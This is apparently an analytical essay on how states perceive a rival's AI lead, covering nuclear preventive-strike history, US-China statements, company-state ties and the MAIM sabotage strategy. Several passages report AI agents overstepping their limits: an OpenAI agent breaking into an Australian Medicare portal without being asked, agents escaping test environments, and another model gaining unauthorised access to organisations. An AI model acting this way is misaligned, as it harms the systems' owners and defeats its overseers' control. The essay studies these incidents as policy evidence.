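A government's view of another country can change greatly within a few years. In 1977, Israel asked Iran to join it in attacking Iraq's nuclear programme. Iran refused, but in 1980, after Iraq invaded, Iranian aircraft bombed Iraq's Osiraq reactor on their way back from another raid. Israel destroyed the reactor in 1981. By then, a revolution in Iran had replaced the Shah with a government hostile to Israel. In June 2025, Israel attacked Iran's own nuclear programme, and the United States later joined the attack.

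Soviet views of China changed in a similar way. The Soviet Union helped with China's nuclear programme in the 1950s, then considered bombing it in 1969, after the two countries fell out and clashed on their border. The Communist Party, led by Mao Zedong, ruled China throughout, so a new type of government cannot explain the change.

These cases support Wendt, because governments reacted differently to the same country once they saw it as an enemy. They also support Mearsheimer's warning that friendship may not last. If Israel had tolerated an Iranian bomb in 1977 because it trusted the Shah, it would have faced a hostile, nuclear-armed Iran two years later.

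#### Whether attackers avoid democracies

Fuhrmann reports that every strike on the nuclear facilities of a state without nuclear weapons hit a non-democracy, even though Australia, Britain, France and India all built or considered building the bomb. He suggests that legislatures and courts make democratic leaders more predictable. Brent Scowcroft, the American national security adviser during the 1991 Gulf War, thought that Saddam Hussein's erratic behaviour made an Iraqi bomb more dangerous.

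But rivals have also considered or attempted attacks on democracies' nuclear facilities. According to Fuhrmann, Egypt had plans to destroy Israel's Dimona facility in 1967, and Pakistan considered attacking Indian installations in 1984. Iraq fired missiles at Dimona in 1991 and missed, though Israel had nuclear weapons by then. India was also considering attacks on Pakistan in the early 1980s, when India was a democracy and Pakistan was under military rule. A history of war seems to have mattered more to these rivals than the other side's form of government.

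It is also hard to separate the effect of democracy from that of alliance. Australia, Britain and France were all democracies and allies of the United States, the country best able to attack their facilities. There are too few cases of friendly dictatorships and hostile democracies with nuclear programmes to tell how much each factor contributed.

### Separating fear from the difficulty of attacking

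Israel and the United States both considered bombing the same Syrian reactor. In 2007, Israel's prime minister, Ehud Olmert, asked George W. Bush to destroy it. Bush thought the mission would be easy but that bombing a sovereign country without warning would cause severe political damage. Israel attacked instead, although its military was much weaker than that of the United States, so the difficulty of the strike cannot explain why only Israel acted. Israel had more to lose if Syria got the bomb, because it bordered Syria and had fought it several times. The two governments may also have expected different political damage from an attack.

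North Korea's case shows that fear alone may not be enough to cause a preventive attack. William Perry, the American defence secretary during the 1994 crisis, later said the government had been ready to risk a war to stop North Korea's nuclear programme. It did not attack, partly because officials expected a war to be very destructive and partly because North Korea agreed to a deal. American officials also feared China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. They discussed options including nuclear strikes and sabotage by Taiwanese agents, but they let China carry out its first nuclear test in 1964.

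In Fuhrmann's account, concern about condemnation also helped to stop India from bombing Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta. Indira Gandhi approved an attack but called it off at the last minute. These examples seem to conflict with the statistical finding that the prospect of retaliation or condemnation did not deter attackers. The explanation may be that the study counted attacks that governments seriously considered as well as those they carried out. If the risk of retaliation or condemnation stops governments only at the last stage, it would have little effect on how often they consider attacking. Fear of a rival would then explain why a state starts planning an attack, and the expected response would help to determine whether it goes ahead.

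Iran's government had been hostile to Israel since 1979, but Israel did not openly attack Iran's nuclear programme until 2025, so hostility alone cannot explain the timing. By then Iran had enriched much more uranium, which made its programme more alarming. Israel had also damaged Iranian air defences in 2024 and badly weakened Hezbollah, the Lebanese group that Iran had long supported partly as a way to retaliate. The danger grew at about the same time as the harm Israel could expect from attacking fell, so it is impossible to say which change mattered more.

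Before those strikes, Fuhrmann thought an attack on Iran was much less likely to succeed than one on a country with a single vital reactor, because Iran had several important sites. Israel and the United States attacked anyway. AI projects that spread their computing power over many data centres might be similarly hard to destroy, but a frightened enough rival might still attack them.

Many of the recorded attacks on nuclear facilities also took place during wars that were being fought for other reasons. Allied forces attacked a heavy-water plant in occupied Norway during the Second World War, Iran and Iraq bombed each other's reactors during their war in the 1980s, and American aircraft struck Iraqi nuclear sites in 1991. The attackers had already accepted most of the risks and losses of fighting, so a history of violent conflict looks like a better predictor of attacks than it would be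 for states at peace. States have attacked nuclear facilities only a few times outside such wars.

In most of these cases, a strong state was deciding whether to stop a weaker one from catching up. The survey scenarios are similar, since Bell and Quek told Chinese respondents that the target's conventional forces were half as strong as China's. A rival of the leading AI power might be the weaker side, with less ability to attack and more to fear from retaliation. Egypt's plan to attack Dimona in 1967 shows that weaker states do consider such attacks. Germany's decision to build a fleet against Britain is probably a better guide to what a weaker rival would do first, especially if it could not destroy the leader's project.

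## How the United States and China see each other's lead

American companies have the best AI, so Chinese writers are responding to a lead that already exists, while American writers mostly describe a Chinese lead they fear. Outsiders can't read either government's secret assessments of the other, so they rely on speeches, newspapers and strategy papers, which are written for particular audiences. A Chinese ambassador who talks to an American magazine wants to influence Americans. The Communist Party's theory journal mainly addresses Party officials, so it is better evidence of what China's leaders want those officials to believe.

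### Chinese complaints about containment

On 30 September 2026, a few days after Xi Jinping visited Washington, *Newsweek* published an interview with Xie Feng, China's ambassador to the United States. According to ChinaTechNews' *China warns US against creating ‘iron curtain’ around AI* (2026), Xie urged Washington to cooperate with China rather than draw an "iron curtain" around AI. He said the relationship should be "a race of catching up with one another", without a winner and a loser.

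Xie had been using this image for months. In May he warned against an "Iron Curtain" in AI and a "Star Wars-style rivalry", according to a report republished by the Gansu government (2026). A week before the *Newsweek* interview, he called it a "silicon curtain" in the Party newspaper *People's Daily*, according to *中国驻美国大使谢锋*, from the news site 钛媒体 (TMTPost). The warning was therefore a standing position rather than a reaction to any one American decision. Xie was objecting that the United States would keep the technology from China, which is a milder fear than that it would use the technology to subdue China.

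Some Chinese experts see even American proposals to slow AI development as attempts to contain China. In September 2026, several heads of American AI companies called for slower development, and Donald Trump played down the idea. Experts who spoke to *Global Times*, a Party-owned newspaper, thought both positions were meant to hold China back and preserve American technological hegemony. The Russian state outlet Sputnik repeated their argument in *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026). If Chinese officials agree, an American offer to slow down might do little to reassure them, because they would suspect it was meant to lock in the American lead.

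China's fear for its regime appears in more general statements. In November 2025, Xie listed four "red lines" that the United States should not cross: Taiwan, democracy and human rights, China's political path and system, and its right to development (McCarthy, *China warns Taiwan and human rights remain among its ‘red lines’*). Garekar (2026), in *China has laid out its red lines; what are America’s?*, found the same four in force during Xi's visit. The second and third protect the Party's rule and the fourth covers access to technology, but none mentions AI.

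In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy points out that the United States has sometimes pursued regime change against governments that challenged its core interests, and that a decisive American advantage would leave China open to the same treatment. He thinks there is about a 70% chance that China would expect near-total disempowerment (either the Chinese Communist Party losing power or China ceasing to be a great power) if the United States alone developed superintelligence. But he adds that the United States might find that overthrowing the Party was not worth the trouble, especially if some Chinese warheads had survived.

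The 70% figure is an outsider's estimate of what Chinese leaders would think. Xie and the *Global Times* experts talk about hegemony and exclusion, not about American AI bringing down the Party. But officials who feared that might not say so, because they would be admitting how vulnerable they thought the Party was.

### Chinese doubts about the American approach

Many Chinese scientists doubt that American companies are taking the right approach to AI. *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) collects statements by senior scientists who think it unwise to rely on large language models as the only path to human-level AI. CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that published the report, also describes significant Chinese spending on alternatives.

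Researchers in the two countries also expect AGI to arrive in different ways, according to an essay by Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, quoted in *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026). Chinese researchers tend to imagine it emerging slowly, through robots that learn from the physical world, while Americans are more likely to imagine software that improves itself very quickly. Each view fits its country's strengths, since China has a strong robotics industry but few advanced chips, and the United States has many advanced chips but a weaker robotics industry.

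Others doubt that the American investment will pay off. In *China's AI Strategy*, Di predicts that America's "AI bubble" will burst and considers China's industry more resilient. In an essay summarised by ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026), Jiang Yuhao argues that huge spending has raised productivity among software developers and data-centre operators but hardly anywhere else.

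Chinese policy puts more weight on using AI throughout the economy. The AI+ plan of August 2025 set adoption targets of 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Yang Jianlei (2026) explains the thinking behind this approach in a Party journal article, *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* ("The Stronger AI Becomes, the More We Need What?"). He calls AI a new "production tool" with no will of its own. He admits that China still depends on foreign high-end training chips and has been better at following than at inventing. But he thinks competition is moving from model size to industrial use, where China has plentiful electricity, millions of factories and a huge market.

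A government that believed all this would want to catch up but would see no emergency, because it would think a decisive advantage unlikely. However, its doubts about language models might be wrong, and Delaney warns that China could then be "blindsided" by American superintelligence. Chinese leaders would become afraid suddenly and late, with little time left to negotiate.

### Chinese military writers

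In January 2025 *PLA Daily*, the newspaper of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), printed a full-page article urging readers to guard against "an adversary's AGI surprise strike". The article, *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* (Rong and Hu, 2025), was by two scholars at China's National Defense University. One of them, Hu Xiaofeng, had been a major general and designed the army's first large computer wargaming system. Rong and Hu argue that AGI would do far more than improve existing weapons, because it would speed up science itself. In their view, attack would become easier than defence, so the best way to defend would be to strike first. They add that the weaker side in an unequal war might never get a chance to act.

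This resembles the reasoning behind preventive attack, but Rong and Hu are writing about wars fought with AGI. They do not propose bombing data centres or name the United States as the adversary. Much of the article is about other worries, including whether humans could control AGI. Its English translator found no follow-up and reports that Chinese military writing in 2025 and 2026 turned to practical matters such as procurement and the use of DeepSeek's models.

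Later sources fit that description. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Chinese army's most ambitious goal is to match or exceed American military power by the middle of the century. Planners who expected the United States to gain a decisive advantage within a few years would be unlikely to accept that date. In April 2026, *PLA Daily* called for faster adoption of AI after American and Israeli forces used it throughout their campaign against Iran. According to Liu's *Iran war shows ‘strategic value’ of AI for China’s military*, the commentary was about AI that analyses intelligence and picks targets. The Chinese army could fear better American targeting software without thinking that the United States is about to become unbeatable.

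### Whether Beijing expects a moment of decisive disadvantage

Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at RAND, writes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that Chinese experts "do not perceive an approaching moment of profound strategic disadvantage". He says they expect a gradual competition in which the spread of AI matters as much as the quality of the best model, and free open models win China influence abroad. He adds that this could change if a single threshold appeared that forced one side to face the possibility of defeat.

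Mazarr bases this on other people's reports, which have two weaknesses. The Chinese term 通用人工智能 can mean either AGI or just general-purpose AI, so analysts disagree about what officials are promising in policy documents. And the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh found little evidence of a government drive for AGI in 2025 but acknowledged that he could not see into China's defence sector.

By late 2026, the evidence about China's aims was less clear. ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* notes that the new Five-Year Plan distinguishes 通用人工智能 from general-purpose large models, which makes the milder translation, "general-purpose AI", hard to defend. Thompson reports that a leaked transcript from May showed that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, was devoted to building AGI. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) says the Chinese company Zhipu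 wants its next model to be "fully self-training".

In mid-November, *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, warned about an "intelligence explosion". Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called the warning the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative outlet. However, some readers took it as the journal's own view, and it did not call for slower development. An article on the journal's website repeated the warning later that month. *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026) ("What Practical Challenges Face Global AI Governance") argues that AI might develop goals that differ from people's expectations and threaten human survival.

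Even so, the *Qiushi* writer fears the AI rather than the country that builds it, arguing that the danger crosses borders and that no state can handle it alone. The writer does complain, citing the World Bank, that a few rich countries hold 87% of large models, but objects that this leaves developing countries with little say over the rules. Fang Binxing, an engineer known for his work on China's internet censorship, gave a similar warning on 20 November. He used OpenAI's escaped agents as an example but blamed a training method that rewards results at the expense of rules, 光明网 (Guangming Online) reports in *如何给智能体划边界* (2026), and Chinese companies also use that method.

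The minister of state security, Chen Yixin, also published an essay on AI in September. A column in The Straits Times, *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), places the essay in the context of Beijing's more immediate fear that people will use AI to tear society apart. The regime certainly fears this, but Chinese users could do it with Chinese models.

Mazarr's claim is therefore partly right. Chinese institutions take AGI more seriously than they did in 2025, and at least one important journal has raised the possibility of sudden change. But in public they have not linked such change to an American victory. When Trump adopted the term "super intelligence" in September, CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026) reported that China's foreign ministry said only that it "attaches importance" to the new wording. The two countries also agreed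 to hold talks on AI. These public statements are limited evidence of what Chinese leaders believe, because censors control what China's newspapers print and a government planning sabotage would not announce its fears. Delaney expects China's awareness to grow greatly in the coming years.

### American views of a Chinese lead

American officials are much more open about wanting to win. An executive order of January 2025 made it national policy to sustain and enhance America's "global AI dominance". The White House called its AI Action Plan, published that July, *Winning the Race*. In September 2026 Trump said he wanted to stay ahead of China because "whoever wins AI wins", according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump downplays AI curbs as US races China for tech lead* (2026). According to Sheehan's summary for Thompson, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent believes that a China with superintelligence could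 destroy America's cyber and nuclear capabilities and make America permanently subservient.

American officials express fear of a rival's decisive strategic advantage far more directly than Chinese officials do. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces this fear to three ideas that became popular in Washington after the release of ChatGPT: AGI was close, it would arrive suddenly, and whoever got it first would dominate for good. In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI. Congress was free to ignore the advice, so it shows how worried the commissioners were rather than what the government had decided.

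Company leaders also argue that it matters whether the country leading in AI is a democracy. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that a coalition of democracies should gain a clear advantage in powerful AI, use it to secure military superiority, and offer to share the benefits with countries that supported the coalition. OpenAI told the White House in 2025 that AI built on democratic principles should prevail over authoritarian Chinese AI. These companies stand to gain if Washington believes it is in a race, because it is then more willing to help them and slower to regulate them. The argument may still be right, but their interest in it is a reason to look for support from people who have no such stake.

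Such support is mixed. Sheehan says that nuclear security specialists find it very hard to accept that superintelligence would bring a decisive advantage. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, agrees that the rivalry is real but questions whether the first country to reach AGI would win permanently. The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025) argued that China was not trying to reach AGI first. Events in 2026 have weakened that last objection, though a Chinese company that wants AGI may still lack the chips to build it first.

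American policy is also less consistent than the speeches. Washington tightened its controls on chips in November 2026, days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (China Money Network, 2026) reports that Trump then called Xi a friend and told him they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge of things". Afterwards he said they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. If Trump meant what he told Xi, he trusts Xi personally, and that trust would be of little use if either man left office before one country gained a decisive advantage.

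One explanation for the inconsistency is that American officials do not expect to lose. Mazarr writes that they assume they are ahead and can stay there. An essay in American Affairs calls this overconfident, because Americans judge the race by the measures they favour, such as test scores and the size of data centres, and seldom by the ones China emphasises. American officials have not yet had to decide what to do about a Chinese lead. If they found themselves behind, the belief that the winner takes everything would give them a stronger motive for preventive attack than Chinese officials have so far expressed.

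### Which fears depend on the leader

Only some of these fears would disappear if a different country led. The last column of the table is a judgement, because nobody has asked officials in either country how they would feel about another country leading.

| Fear | Who has expressed it | Which other leaders would cause it |
|---|---|---|
| The leader will overthrow the Communist Party | Western analysts, on China's behalf | Only one that wanted to change China's political system |
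| The leader will keep technology from others | Chinese officials | Any that restricted access |
| The leader will launch a surprise attack | Chinese military writers | Any hostile military power |
| The leader will disable nuclear and cyber defences | American officials | Any hostile military power |
| The leader will spread authoritarian values | American company leaders | Only a non-democracy |
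| The AI will escape human control | Chinese and American experts | Any, including one's own country |

In the 1980s, Japanese companies overtook American ones in memory chips. Japan was a democracy and a close ally, yet many American officials treated its success as a threat, and in 1987 the United States put tariffs on Japanese electronics. It did not consider using force. This suggests that Americans would resent losing the lead to anyone but would fear for their survival only if the new leader were an enemy.

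In 1969 the Soviet Union, also a communist country, considered bombing China's nuclear sites, so the leading AI state does not have to be a democracy to look dangerous to Beijing. Delaney's definition of disempowerment combines the loss of great-power standing with regime change, but a rival's lead could threaten one without the other. A Russian or Indian lead might threaten China's standing, but neither country has a record of promoting democracy in China. An American promise not to seek regime change would therefore address China's fear of regime change but not its fear of losing standing.

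### Russia and third countries

Russia is far behind both countries. Delaney suggests that it may have more reason than China to sabotage a leading project, because it cannot hope to compete otherwise. Vladimir Putin said in 2017 that whoever leads in AI will rule the world, and added that he would not want anyone to have a monopoly. In 2023 he complained that Western models ignored Russian culture, and called their dominance in Russia unacceptable. His 2017 statement would also apply to a Chinese lead, but his 2023 complaint was mainly about the West. Russia's friendlier relations with China might make Chinese models easier for it to accept.

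Elsewhere, the public trusts neither leader very much. For *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), the Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries whom they trusted to regulate AI effectively. The median share who trusted the European Union was 53%, compared with 37% for the United States and 27% for China. The leader's identity matters to these respondents, but the gap between the United States and China is only ten points, and the EU is not close to leading. Pew's question was about regulation, and someone who trusts the EU to write good rules might not trust it with superintelligence.

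Governments can choose differently from their citizens. China's leaders appeal to poorer countries by calling for a fairer system with the United Nations at its centre. Their foreign ministry did so again in September 2026, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). Chinese companies also give away models that anyone can run. According to an article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, these models have found customers abroad, including American technology companies. A user who downloads such a model does not need to trust Beijing to keep supplying it, so its popularity is weak evidence that the same user would accept China as the only country with superintelligence.

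## How a leading AI company looks to foreign governments

The leading AI companies are private, so a foreign government that fears their lead has to decide whether it is dealing with a business or with the United States.

Chinese military researchers seem to have seen a foreign company's AI success as militarily important as early as 2016. In March of that year AlphaGo, a program from the London laboratory DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. The program had no military use, and DeepMind's main link to the United States was that Google had bought it in 2014. The win still led to seminars at high levels of the Chinese army, according to an article on Lawfare, a website about national security law.

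Xiao (2025), in *Three Papers on the International Political Economy of AI*, used a collection of more than 11,000 Chinese military publications to measure the army's reaction to AlphaGo. To estimate how much the army would have written about AI without AlphaGo, Xiao used a synthetic control, which combines other data into a comparison that matches the actual trend before the event. Military publications on AI rose significantly after AlphaGo. Xiao also read what the researchers wrote and found that they took DeepMind's abilities as a signal of American power in AI. In a passage that Patell and Guest quote, Xiao concludes that they viewed private firms' capabilities "as an extension of state capabilities".

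A rise in publications is evidence of interest rather than fear, and researchers who wanted funding had a reason to describe AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, as an American threat. Some Chinese writers also blamed Washington directly. *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI*, a study of 140 Chinese articles, quotes an author at a state-owned electronics company who thought the Pentagon's research plans were meant to widen its lead over potential opponents. Readers who already believed that would have seen AlphaGo as another example of this.

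Americans have drawn similar conclusions about Chinese companies. DeepSeek grew out of a private hedge fund, yet American Affairs notes that policymakers widely called its January 2025 release a "Sputnik moment". RUSI's *What Would a ‘Sputnik Moment’ for US–China AI Competition Look Like?* describes fears that China, rather than one company, was leapfrogging the United States, though it argues that the release was no turning point. *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), from the USCC, which advises Congress on China, refers to "ostensibly private" Chinese work on AI models. *Red Lines* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, goes further and argues that the Communist Party "collapses the boundaries between state, military, and private sector".

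This suspicion has some basis. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* examined 338 suppliers of AI-related goods and services to the Chinese military. Almost three-quarters reported no state ownership, and this group won 764 contracts, more than either of the other two types of supplier. Private ownership is therefore a poor guide to whether a Chinese company works for the military, and a Chinese analyst could say the same about American companies.

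### What ties a company to its government

Defence contracts are the most visible link between leading AI companies and the US military. In July 2025, the Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The sums are small for these companies, but the contracts give the military early experience with the best models, and a rival government cannot easily find out what the military uses them for.

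Export law lets a government decide which foreigners may buy a company's products. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May, before companies had to comply. Chinese officials would still have learned that the US government claimed the right to decide where the models could be exported. To them, a company's own refusal to sell to China also looks much the same as a government ban.

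Governments can also give companies orders. The American Foreign Policy Council's *Defense Technology Briefing Issue 26* interprets Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law as obliging Chinese technology companies to cooperate with the army and the security services. In the United States, the Defense Production Act lets the president make companies fill government orders first, and the CLOUD Act lets courts demand data that American companies store abroad. Unlike Chinese companies, American companies can challenge these demands in independent courts. But a lawsuit takes months, and a rival worried about a sudden AI breakthrough might not expect a judge to act in time.

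Intelligence sharing is harder to see from outside. An AI company may notice hackers misusing its models, while a spy agency may know who the hackers are, so both gain from sharing information. The agencies have become more public about AI. iTnews (2026), in *"Must act now" to counter AI-borne cyber attacks*, reported a joint warning from the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. A rival that knows a company is in contact with these agencies may assume that they can also use its unreleased models.

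Even if a company is completely independent today, its government might later nationalise it or take control of it in some looser way.

The rival's estimate of the chance of abuse, q in the earlier section on preventive war, can include this. Let g be the rival's estimate of the chance that the company's government will control its AI by then. The chance of abuse is then:

q = g × (chance that the government would abuse it) + (1 − g) × (chance that the company would abuse it)

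Suppose a rival puts the chance of abuse at 0.6 if the government controls the AI and 0.1 if the company does. If the rival thinks the company will probably stay independent (g = 0.2), q is 0.20. If it thinks a government takeover is nearly certain (g = 0.9), q is 0.55, almost as high as if the government led openly. But for a friendly country that puts both chances at 0.1, q is 0.1 whatever happens to the company. The company's ties to the state should therefore matter much more to China than to Australia.

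### Disputes between companies and Washington

American AI companies sometimes disagree with their government. In September 2026, the heads of several companies pleaded at the United Nations for regulation of the technology they were building, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). Trump rejected calls for countries to rein in AI together that same week, according to AAP News' *'Wait and see'*.

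The Chinese experts who talked to *Global Times* that month were suspicious of both the companies and Washington, so they did not take this as proof that the companies do not speak for Washington, though a foreign government could have. Anthony Albanese, Australia's prime minister, kept pressing for guardrails despite Trump's opposition. He did not want to leave the matter to the companies either, and told the General Assembly that the UN's mission could not be "subcontracted to the world's richest companies", according to Global Issues' *Australia urges global cooperation on climate, AI checks and international law* (2026).

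In a sharper dispute earlier in 2026, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon threatened to compel it under the Defense Production Act. By June relations had improved enough for iTnews to run the headline "Trump no longer views Anthropic as national security threat". The refusal is evidence that American laboratories are not simply arms of the state, but a cautious rival would probably give more weight to the threat, because it suggests that the state might force them to serve it and was made when much less than a decisive advantage was at stake.

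### The breach of Australia's Medicare portal

Australia is a close American ally, so it had little reason to treat OpenAI as a hostile power. On 18 June 2026, OpenAI's researchers asked an internal AI agent to look into public spending on medicines. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next, using documents that the government gave to parliament. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency. It then hacked into another agency's portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, where it read internal program files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

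OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of agent runs. OpenAI told Australia on 10 September, twelve weeks after the breach, by emailing a public address for reporting security flaws. Australian officials saw the email the next day, and nine days passed before the prime minister's office heard about it. Government staff then worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they did.

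Albanese, the Australian prime minister, telephoned OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to express "extreme concern". In the transcript of his *Press conference* (2026), he says the delay and the way OpenAI notified the government were unacceptable. According to ABC News, Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, described the stolen data as "not particularly sensitive" and was more troubled that nobody had asked the agent to break in.

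Australia treated the breach as a matter for its own law. Albanese set up a taskforce and sought advice on whether anyone had committed a crime. The government's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* considered new criminal offences, reporting duties for AI companies and closer cooperation with them. In November the government said it would create an AI safety regulator, as ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reported. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) adds that the government planned "significant penalties".

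At the press conference, a journalist asked whether a state was behind the breach. Albanese later said he assumed OpenAI had commercial reasons for researching medicine spending. The incident put Australia's technology ties with the United States under more scrutiny, according to The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI* (2026), but Albanese publicly complained about the company.

China might be less willing to accept a commercial explanation. If the same agent had broken into a Chinese military server, officials who see American companies as extensions of the state would probably have suspected an American intelligence operation. An explanation from OpenAI twelve weeks later would have come too late to prevent a crisis, and those officials might not have believed it.

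### The European Commission's inquiries

The European Union's dispute with OpenAI and Anthropic also began with escaped agents. In summer 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three organisations. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that both companies had volunteered documents about the incidents. The Commission's AI Office found the documents insufficient and formally requested more information.

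Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that by early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of the two companies, which might open that month or in January. It wanted to know more about the breaches and whether they had affected any EU-based organisations. A spokesperson would confirm only that it was assessing the companies' replies. The Commission could fine each company up to 3% of its yearly sales, but it might not win, because the EU's AI Act exempts research and both incidents happened during tests. Constantin (2026) reported in October, in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, that lawyers disagreed about whether the law applies.

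Both cases show that friendly governments will not simply accept an AI company's account of what its systems have done. They are weaker evidence that governments distrust companies more than they would other leading AI actors. A government laboratory whose agent hacked a foreign ministry would also have caused anger, and might have kept the breach secret. Australian and European officials doubted the companies' control of their own systems and, in Australia's case, their openness, but did not accuse the companies of seeking power over them.

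The companies' private status affected what the two governments could do. States are largely immune from other countries' courts, so Australia could not prosecute the Pentagon, and the Commission could not fine it.

### Less able to conquer, but harder to trust

A company has no army and no territory to expand, so foreign governments have less reason to fear that it will invade them. It usually wants foreign customers, and it gains nothing from changing China's political system. This is the best argument that rivals would accept a company's lead more readily than a state's. The argument is weaker if the company has superintelligence, which might let it do great harm through hacking or influence campaigns without soldiers. A small group of executives might also face fewer checks than an elected government.

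A company's promises are also less reliable than a government's in some ways. A company cannot sign a treaty, and a new chief executive or owner could abandon its policies. Even a sincere promise never to help with an attack on China would give Beijing little assurance if the American government could override it. A promise from that government would at least come from the people able to order such an attack.

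Governments with large markets can punish a company that breaks its word. A company with yearly sales of $50 billion would risk a fine of up to $1.5 billion under EU law, and might lose access to European customers. China has little of this leverage, because OpenAI and Anthropic do not sell their models there. A company's promises may therefore reassure the EU more than they reassure China. But a fine of that size would not deter a company that expected its AI to make it more powerful than any government.

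Hacking a company may also provoke a weaker response than hacking a state. In 2014, hackers whom the US government linked to North Korea wrecked computers at the film studio Sony Pictures. Barack Obama called it cyber-vandalism rather than an act of war, and the United States responded with sanctions. It would probably react more strongly to an attack on a company whose models its military used. A missile strike on a company's data centre in Texas would be an attack on American soil, so a rival could not expect the same restraint.

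The table combines these effects. It uses the chances of abuse given above and the case from the earlier section's table in which an advantage and a successful attack are both somewhat likely. The numbers are again only illustrative.

| How the rival sees the company | g | q | Cost of attacking | Attack threshold | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probably independent, and its government would do little to defend it | 0.2 | 0.20 | 3 | 0.10 | Attack |
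| Probably independent, but its government would defend it | 0.2 | 0.20 | 10 | 0.33 | Wait |
| Almost certain to come under its government, which would defend it | 0.9 | 0.55 | 10 | 0.33 | Attack |
| Almost certain to come under its government, which might use nuclear weapons | 0.9 | 0.55 | 20 | 0.67 | Wait |

The rival fears the company least in the first two rows, but it still attacks in the first because it would lose little by attacking. A company that convinced China of its independence from Washington would therefore not necessarily be safer. China would have less reason to fear it, but might also expect less retaliation for an attack. The company would be safest if China thought it independent and still expected the United States to defend it. That combination is hard to make believable, because a promise to defend the company is a sign of close ties.

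## Sabotage and preventive attack against a leading AI project

Probably the most widely discussed strategy for superintelligence, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), assumes that governments will sabotage one another's AI projects. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang argue that great powers will disable any foreign project that could give one country control over the others, and that fear of this could stop countries from seeking such control. MAIM is named after the mutual assured destruction that deters nuclear war.

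### How MAIM would work

Hendrycks and colleagues start from the claim that "superpowers will not accept a large disadvantage in AI capabilities." They argue that a country that alone had superintelligence might overpower the others as completely as the Conquistadors overpowered the Aztecs, or might lose control of the AI, which would then threaten everyone. A rival that waited might be unable to prevent either outcome, so they expect it to try to disable the leading project first.

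In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) explain why a small lead might be enough. They describe a possible "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems take over AI research completely and each generation designs the next. They quote OpenAI's Sam Altman on the possibility of doing a decade of research in a year. At that speed, a country with a three-month head start would have done two and a half years of research before its rival began.

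A rival that saw this happening would start with mild measures and escalate if the leader carried on. These could range from covertly interfering with a model's training to physically damaging the leader's facilities. Unlike nuclear deterrence, which relies on retaliation after an attack, MAIM relies on acting beforehand. Hendrycks and Khoja compare it to the American effort to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They add that the leader only has to expect that somebody will sabotage its project, and doesn't need to know who.

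Hendrycks and his co-authors think states would threaten each other's projects in any case. They propose several ways to make this less dangerous:

- States say in advance what kinds of AI project would lead them to escalate, and keep discussing it as the technology changes.
- They avoid fortifying their own projects so heavily that others see it as preparation for a bid for dominance.
- They build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.
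- They let each other check what their data centres are doing, at first through tolerated spying and later through inspections.

These measures are meant to prevent a rush to build superintelligence for some years, until states can agree on something more reliable. But they require the leader to leave its most valuable project open to sabotage. It would accept this only if it feared the alternatives, such as a preventive war, more than it wanted to win.

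### Whether it matters who leads

Delaney assumes that the United States leads and China carries out the sabotage, but notes that the same logic would apply if the two countries swapped roles or if Russia took China's place. Hendrycks and Khoja likewise expect powerful states to see any rival with sole access to superintelligence as an imminent threat. They write that an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes would not reassure Russia.

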